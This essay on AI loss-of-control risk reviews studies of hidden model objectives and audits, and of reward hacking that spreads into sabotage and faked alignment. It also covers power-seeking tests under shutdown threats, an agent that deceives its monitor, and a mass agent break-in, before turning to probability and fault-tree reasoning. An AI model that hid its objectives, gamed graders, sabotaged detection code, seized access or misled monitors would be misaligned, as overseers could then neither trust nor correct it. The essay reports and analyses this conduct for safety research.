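A trigger is a definite thing to look for, but an auditor who suspects that a model has a bad objective may have no idea what that objective is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the AI systems that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One of these biases favoured recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three worked it out. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could also study its weights and training data.

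That result is encouraging for auditors inside AI companies, but not for outsiders who can only chat with the model. The exercise tested only one model, though, and a team can do it only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers made 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. One version, for example, favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

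The investigator made ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tool, which had a second AI system write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internal workings helped less. The hardest group of models had learned from examples of the behaviour and then gone through the stronger training against confession. For this group, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

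The investigator, Haiku 4.5, was a small model even when Sheshadri and colleagues used it, so a more capable one would probably do better. But the test was also easier than a real audit, because the investigator knew there was something to find. A real auditor has to decide when to stop looking without knowing whether anything is there. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually throughout a model's training.

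Repeating an audit doesn't fully solve the problem either. Using conversation alone, the investigator identified one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. An auditor who ran it 16 times would get the right answer once, but would have to pick it out from the wrong ones. With the best tools, the investigator found the same bias in 15 of 16 runs. A flaw that one method misses may therefore be easy to find with another, but the auditor doesn't know in advance which method will work.

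### Flaws that training produces by itself

Reward hacking can arise in training without anyone planting it. A coding model that gets a reward whenever its program passes the tests may learn to tamper with the tests. AI companies have known for years that this happens, so the flaw is not hidden in the ordinary sense. But they may not know what else a model learns when it learns to cheat.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training process. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code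 12% of the time.

Standard safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. A developer who tested it mainly by chatting would have concluded that the training had worked. This result is better evidence for the hidden-flaw premise than a planted backdoor, because the misbehaviour spread without anyone designing it and the safety training then hid part of it. Google's accidental penalty on a model's written reasoning, described in the previous section, had a similar effect.

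The experiment was somewhat artificial because the researchers supplied the information about cheating and chose tasks on which cheating was possible. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks mostly stopped its misbehaviour from spreading, although it still cheated. A likely explanation is that a model learns something worse about itself from breaking a rule than from doing something permitted. Giving permission works only if developers know that a task rewards cheating, and they may not know this about every task.

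Reinforcement learning might also teach models to try to satisfy the grader rather than the people it stands in for. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader would reward.

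A model like this could be very hard to catch with ordinary tests. If the grader rewards good work, the model does good work, whatever its motive. The motive affects its behaviour only where the grader's criteria differ from what users want, and developers would correct the grader if they knew about those cases. At the utility, an agent that wanted to please its users and one that wanted to please its grader might produce identical software for years, until they met a fault that the grader didn't count.

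But this was one run of one model, and companies don't release models without safety training. Højmark and colleagues measured which way reinforcement learning pushed the model, not how far a finished product would go in that direction. Their method should also help auditors, because it separates two motives that normally lead to the same behaviour.

### How strong the evidence is

Most of these experiments use artificial settings, so it is hard to know how much they reveal about AI systems in ordinary use. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) tried to judge this systematically in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including reward hacking, strategic deception and the ability of AI systems to copy themselves.

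For each property that a study examined, three reviewers independently asked about three kinds of validity:

- **Construct validity:** does the study measure the property it claims to measure? A model that breaks the rules of a game may be reward hacking, or it may have misunderstood the instructions.
- **Content validity:** does the study cover the whole property, or only one narrow form of it?
- **External validity:** would the result hold outside the experiment?

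The reviewers rated each kind "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. A single "insufficient" made the study's evidence "speculative". If most of the ratings were "proceed with caution", the evidence made the property "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on whether the result counted for or against it. The evidence could make the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible" only if most of the ratings were "reasonable". They then combined the studies of each property.

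Uuk and colleagues rate six of the eight properties, and loss of control as a whole, as weakly plausible. They call the evidence on self-copying speculative because the two studies disagreed. They rate situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as weakly implausible, but that rating could change if they scored the studies more generously. No study had high external validity.

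"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and which way it points, not the probability of the danger. The rating could apply to both a 1% risk and a 60% risk if researchers had studied them only in artificial experiments. Better experiments could raise it to "highly plausible" even if the danger stayed the same. Uuk and colleagues don't estimate how likely the eight properties together are to lead to loss of control, because nobody has a tested model of how they combine.

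The review is useful mainly as a caution against treating a striking demonstration as proof. Some of its verdicts are out of date because it covers models available up to mid-2025. On reward hacking, it relied on two studies. In one, reasoning models that were losing at chess tampered with the game. In the other, models that had practised simpler kinds of cheating sometimes rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, though less than 1% of the time. The reviewers mainly doubted whether models would behave like this without special encouragement.

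The Hugging Face break-in largely settles that question, because it happened during a real evaluation rather than an experiment on cheating. By the review's own standards, the break-in is much better evidence on external validity than either study.

Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may never be able to test realistically and responsibly for the most dangerous properties. For example, it would be irresponsible to give an AI system access to a working power grid to see whether it tries to take control. Strong evidence of danger is therefore likely to be missing even if the danger is real, so its absence offers little reassurance.

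### Whether the flaws are of a catastrophic kind

Most flaws that researchers have found in widely used models are bounded in Barak's sense, because they concern the task at hand. An agent that sought power for its own sake would be more dangerous, but there is much less evidence of such agents.

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested directly whether models would take access they didn't need. The researchers put seven leading models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them 2,800 routine administrative tasks in all. On many of these, extra access would have been useful but wasn't necessary. For instance, a model asked to create an account for an auditor might also quietly give itself full control of the machine. In some runs, the researchers warned the models that they would be shut down if they failed too many tests.

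AI judges looked for signs of power-seeking, and the researchers used human ratings to correct the judges' errors. The corrected rates ranged from zero to about 5%, depending on the model. When the researchers explicitly told a model to seek power, the judges caught it every time, so they probably weren't missing obvious cases. Cheating on the tests and resistance to goal changes were more pronounced.

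These results support Barak's view of current models, but they also show why exceptions are hard to rule out. Each model did about 400 tasks, so one that sought power in 1 task out of 10,000 would have had only a 4% chance of doing so even once. A company running a thousand agents on that model, each doing ten tasks a day, could expect about one such attempt a day. Most of those attempts would probably be clumsy or pointless, like an agent giving itself access it never uses. Azarm and colleagues didn't test whether a model would keep pursuing power from one attempt to the next, as a takeover would require.

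## How the three conditions combine

The argument requires all three conditions in one system at the same time, and the chance of that depends on more than how likely each condition is on its own. Imagine 1,000 utilities, each with an AI agent that changes its grid software. At 900 of them the agent acts without approval, at 500 the engineers can't evaluate its changes in time, and at 100 the agent has a serious flaw that testing has missed. The three conditions then have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. (These figures are invented, and so are the other examples below that don't name a source.)

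### What three separate estimates leave open

All three conditions can hold at no more than 100 of the utilities, because only 100 have a flawed agent. The probability that several things are all true is never higher than the probability of the least likely one, and it can be much lower. If the 100 flawed agents are the same 100 whose changes need approval, no utility meets all three conditions. From the separate figures, we can therefore conclude only that the probability that all three conditions hold is between 0 and 0.1.

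To get a single number, we need the chain rule:

P(A and E and F) = P(A) × P(E | A) × P(F | A and E)

Here *A* means that the agent acts without approval, *E* that the engineers can't evaluate its changes, and *F* that it has a hidden flaw. P(E | A) is the chance that the engineers can't evaluate the changes if the agent acts without approval, and the last factor is the chance of a flaw if both other conditions hold. If the conditions are independent, so that none makes another more or less likely, these conditional chances equal the chances of *E* and *F* on their own. The chance that all three conditions hold is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045, or 45 out of 1,000 utilities.

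But suppose a fifth of the utilities are racing a rival to cut costs. All of these utilities let their agents act without approval, and 90% of them can't evaluate the changes. They also cut back on testing, so half of them have a hidden flaw. The other utilities test thoroughly and find every serious flaw.

| | Racing | Not racing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilities | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Agent acts without approval | 200 | 700 | 900 |
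| Engineers can't evaluate its changes | 180 | 320 | 500 |
| Agent has a hidden flaw | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All three conditions | 90 | 0 | 90 |

The totals for the separate conditions are the same as before, but the joint probability is now 0.2 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09, twice what it would be if the conditions were independent. Someone who surveyed all 1,000 utilities about each condition separately and multiplied the results would underestimate the number of dangerous cases by half.

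Dependence between the conditions can also lower the total. A regulator might allow unapproved changes only from agents that had passed an unusually strict audit, in which case autonomous agents would tend to have fewer flaws. If competition makes the conditions promote one another, the expected total is more than 45 utilities, though still no more than 100. The 0.09 is the chance that all three conditions hold, and control is lost only if the flaw also becomes active and recovery fails.

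### Many deployments

A small chance can become a large one if people take it often enough. Suppose each deployment of an AI agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious failure. With 1,000 independent deployments, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. The three conditions may rarely occur together in any particular system and still be likely to occur together somewhere.

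Deployments of the same model aren't independent, though, because every copy has the same flaws. In the extreme case, the chance of a failure is only 0.1%, but any failure would involve all 1,000 copies at once.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has a certain flaw, and that if it does, each copy has a 1% chance of meeting a situation that triggers it. Each copy still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. But the chance that at least one of a thousand copies fails is now about 10%, and if the model has the flaw, about ten of them can be expected to fail.

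The average number of failures is one in all three cases. When copies share a flaw, failures happen less often but involve more copies. This probably makes loss of control more likely, because a security team that can contain one rogue agent may not be able to contain hundreds. But if the copies fail one at a time, the first failure is a warning about all of them, and the company can withdraw the model before the rest fail.

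Copies can also influence each other. In the Hugging Face break-in, one agent found a way in and about 700 joined the attack. Even if each agent had been very unlikely to attack the site alone, that low probability would have poorly predicted what the group did once they could exchange messages.

### Which condition is worth arguing about

If the three conditions are independent, with probabilities of 0.9 for autonomy, 0.5 for failed evaluation and 0.1 for hidden flaws, their joint probability is 0.045. Halving any one of the three probabilities reduces this to 0.0225, so the least probable condition is not necessarily the one most worth disputing.

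The ratio between the highest and lowest defensible estimates for a condition matters more than how probable that condition is. Suppose everyone puts the chance of a hidden flaw between 0.08 and 0.12, but estimates of the chance that evaluation fails run from 0.1 to 0.9. The disagreement about flaws changes the combined probability by a factor of 1.5, while the disagreement about evaluation changes it by a factor of nine, even though nearly everyone thinks a flaw is less likely than an evaluation failure.

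This works only if the other factors stay the same, which they may not if the conditions depend on each other. Suppose a regulator halves the number of utilities with autonomous agents, from 900 to 450, but only utilities that weren't racing comply. All three conditions still hold at 90 utilities. If the regulator had instead required approval at the 200 racing utilities, autonomy would have fallen only from 900 to 700, but no utility would have met all three conditions. So how much a policy reduces one condition overall can be a poor guide to how much it reduces the combination.

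### Fault trees

Engineers use fault trees to track combinations like these. They put the outcome they want to avoid at the top and work down through its possible causes, using an AND gate where every cause below must occur and an OR gate where one is enough. An event tree runs the other way, starting with a first mishap and following what happens as each safety system works or fails. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies a 1975 study of nuclear reactors as the first large-scale use of both methods to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure.

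The three-condition argument can be drawn as a fault tree with a single AND gate, where autonomy, unverifiable behaviour and hidden flaws together lead to loss of control. A fuller tree would need more conditions under that gate, such as the ability to resist shutdown. It would also need an OR gate above it, because control can be lost passively by a separate route.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a detailed tree for AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Under the top AND gate they put six conditions:

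- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People build a "seed" AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Several of these conditions can be met in more than one way. For instance, people could create a seed AI by emulating a human brain or by using a design unlike the brain.

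Barrett and Baum weren't always sure whether to use an AND gate or an OR gate. For example, developers might try to make an AI's goals safe before launch, while it is improving itself, or both. If success at either stage is enough, the goals are unsafe only when both attempts fail, which is an AND gate. If both attempts must succeed, one failure is enough to make the goals unsafe, which is an OR gate. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals is 25% with the AND gate and 75% with the OR gate. Barrett and Baum marked such gates "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possibility a probability. This seems better than choosing one gate and ignoring the doubt, since the wrong gate can distort the result more than a badly estimated probability.

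Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities for the conditions because the values were too uncertain. Their fault tree also models catastrophe, which is narrower than loss of control as defined here. They assume, for the purposes of the model, that it isn't inherently catastrophic for humanity to lose control of its destiny, so catastrophe also requires the AI to do great harm. The first three of the tree's six conditions come close to loss of control on their own, so putting numbers on all six would give the probability of catastrophe rather than of loss of control.

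Ten years later, estimating the numbers is still the hard part. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, note that these methods suit reactors because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail. AI systems work in open-ended settings, so an analyst will probably miss some failures, and the total may be only a lower bound. Most current models of AI risk also assume that their factors are independent. Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified, because an AI system's abilities tend to rise together. For example, a system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection.

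Allowing for dependence takes a lot of work because the number of pairs to consider grows quickly, from three pairs for three factors to 45 for ten. Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of what depends on what, can represent these links, but standard ones can't contain loops. The argument for dependence describes a loop, in which autonomy leads people to check less, unchecked flaws survive, and flawed AI systems help to build the next ones. An analyst can unroll the loop into a series of years, with this year's flaws affecting next year's autonomy, but each year adds more numbers to guess.

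### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), written in 2021, estimates the probability that six premises about what will happen by 2070 are all true. It gives each premise a percentage that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
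| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems in use seek power and do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses its power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

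The total is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all the premises. The Alignment Newsletter called the 5% a lower bound for the same reason.

Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10% a year later, according to *Power seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, cites the higher figure as an example of the view that catastrophe is unlikely but worth taking seriously.

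Modest changes to the figures can double the total. If the first five were 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the result would be about 10%. Few people could say with confidence whether a premise about 2070 deserves 40% or 46%. Some of the original figures are also out of date. After what AI agents did in 2026, 65% looks low for the first premise. Raising it to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged gives about 8%.

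The argument can be divided up differently from Carlsmith's premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same ground but lists as a separate claim that some AI systems will know what they are and whether they are in training or in use. If a forecaster gave that claim 70% and forgot to raise any other figure to compensate, the overall probability would fall by almost a third only because the argument had been divided differently.

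### Whether more stages mean a lower answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks this problem is bad enough to rule out the method. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each stage and put his overall chance at no more than 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but the probability on prediction markets was 75%.

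A low forecast can be reasonable and still turn out wrong, but Arbital's objection is more specific and concerns the later stages. If Trump had got through the first four stages against expectations, he would evidently have been a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chances in the last two should have been much higher than 50%. People find it hard to revise their estimates that much in response to a success they are only imagining. They also overlook other routes to the outcome, such as winning so many delegates that there is no contest at the convention. And they avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by listing more stages.

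The last of these errors grows quickly with the number of stages. Suppose the correct probability for every stage is 95%, but a cautious forecaster always says 80%. The forecaster's combined probability is then 51% instead of 86% with three stages, and 11% instead of 60% with ten. The three-condition argument is less exposed to this error than Carlsmith's because it has fewer stages, though that may not hold if the conditions it leaves out are added.

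Multiplying conditional chances can't be the mistake, because the chain rule is a theorem. Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) calls the pattern Yudkowsky criticises "a way to screw up predictive modeling", which is a better description than "fallacy". A forecaster can correct the errors by using conditional chances and counting the other routes to the outcome. Listing the stages also lets critics see which figure they disagree with, which a single number would not.

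I find this reply mostly right, but "use conditional chances" is easier to say than to do.

 

A forecaster can check the estimate by taking the conditions in a different order, since the chain rule must give the same total in any order. For the 1,000 utilities, the forecaster could start with the flaw. A tenth of the agents are flawed, all of those are at racing utilities and therefore act without approval, and the engineers at 90% of those utilities can't evaluate the changes. That gives 0.1 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.09, the correct figure. A forecaster who got 0.045 in one order and 0.09 in another would know that at least one of the conditional chances was wrong.

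The choice of outcome can bias the answer too. *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* criticises Carlsmith for asking what a catastrophe would require, when he could have asked what lasting safety would require. Suppose a forecaster tends to say 70% when unsure. If catastrophe requires three things to go wrong, the forecaster gives it a 34% chance. If the forecaster instead considers three things that must go right for safety, safety gets the 34% and catastrophe gets 66%.

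That framing can also mislead. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing many ways for an event to happen can make it look more likely than it is. Ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance, give a total of 65%. If the correct figure for each is 1%, the total is under 10%.

Under the three-condition argument, a single AI system is dangerous only if it meets all three conditions, so the world is safe only if every system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe lacks at least one of them. Forecasters will tend to underestimate the risk if they consider only one system, and to overestimate it if they count thousands of systems as if they were independent.

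Some people who expect catastrophe don't base their case on a set of premises that must all be true. Rob Bensinger, in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, sets out five premises because a philosopher asked for them, but says the real reason is a judgment based on many lines of evidence. Three of the premises describe what will happen "as a strong default". Bensinger accepts that a critic could grant all three and still deny that they are strong enough together. If each of the three has a 90% chance of holding given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all three hold is 73%. At 80% each, it is 51%. Treating the case as a judgment avoids this calculation but makes the case harder to check.

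### A multiplied score

Yao Huang and colleagues tested whether a multiplied score could predict how AI systems behave. Their paper, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, uses the three factors described earlier: misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. The researchers gave 13 models 29 tasks and turned the results into a score between 0 and 1 for each factor. The motive tasks measured traits such as self-preservation and flattery, and the evasion tasks measured traits such as deception and sabotage. The overall score is

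LoC = M × C × E

where *M*, *C* and *E* are the scores for motive, capability and evasion.

The models then went through 400 simulated cases, with 20 variations on each of 20 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that is short of computer memory can shut down another program and tell a monitor that this was routine. A case counted as a failure only if the agent carried out the harmful act and the monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, did not catch it.

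Across the 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This is strong for a set of fairly cheap tests, but with only 13 models, a standard calculation puts the plausible range at roughly 0.54 to 0.95. The score predicted which scenarios a model would fail less well. When Huang and colleagues compared every model on every scenario, the correlation was 0.57.

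A model with a higher score is likely to fail more often than models with lower scores, but the scores are not probabilities of failure. They ranged from 0.06 to 0.17, yet one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, failed 32% of the cases.

### Did multiplying help?

Huang and colleagues multiply the factors because they believe all three are necessary. A correlation of 0.84 would support that belief if multiplying the factors predicted failures better than adding them or using one alone, but they report neither comparison.

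Adding the three scores might have worked about as well as multiplying them. A model that scores 0.4, 0.7 and 0.6 ranks above one that scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 whether we add or multiply. The two methods give sharply different results only for models with lopsided scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have the same sum as three scores of 0.6, but their product is 0 rather than 0.216. To find out whether all three conditions are necessary, researchers would need models that almost completely lack one of them.

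There is some evidence against using capability alone to predict failures. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often. The researchers attribute this to a difference in evasion, which varied more between models than the other factors did. Evasion alone might therefore have predicted the failures nearly as well as the factors combined. Part of the relationship between evasion and failure is built in, because a case counts as a failure only if the agent evades the monitor.

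An experiment on reducing the risk comes closer to a test, but it doesn't settle the matter either. Extra training against Qwen3.5-27B's worst motives cut its failure rate from 32% to 25%. Warning the monitor about the evasion methods the model used most cut the rate from 32% to 30%. Using both cut it to 22%, close to the roughly 23% expected whether the two effects multiply (25% × 30/32) or add (32% − 7% − 2%).

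Each of the 20 scenarios combined a motive, a capability and a form of evasion, so the experiment had no cases with one factor missing for comparison. A better experiment would use eight versions of each scenario, one for each combination of the three factors being present or absent. If all three are necessary, failures should be common only in the version with all three.

### What simulated failures leave out

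The scenarios often gave the agent a reason to do harm. In one, the agent's instructions were to hide a copy of a dangerous program before deleting the original, although the user had asked only for deletion. An agent could follow these harmful instructions without having a hidden flaw or a goal of its own. The failure rates therefore show how models behave when someone pushes them towards harm, but not how often they would act harmfully without that push during ordinary work.

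The cases also ended too early to show a loss of control. An agent that kills another program and fools one monitor has done harm unnoticed, but in these cases nobody then investigated the agent or tried to shut it down. Real companies can use several monitors that are stronger than GPT-4.1. The models might also have behaved differently outside a test, since they averaged 0.71 on tasks that measured whether they could recognise their circumstances, including whether they were being monitored.

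More realistic simulations would help with some of this, but nobody can check the last step, from a simulated failure to a real catastrophe. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk models have no such record, and that waiting for one would defeat the models' purpose. They suggest building several models on different assumptions and looking for conclusions that hold in all of them. For example, two models' estimates of the chance of losing control of the utility's agent might differ tenfold, while both still show that better monitoring would reduce that chance more than another round of testing.
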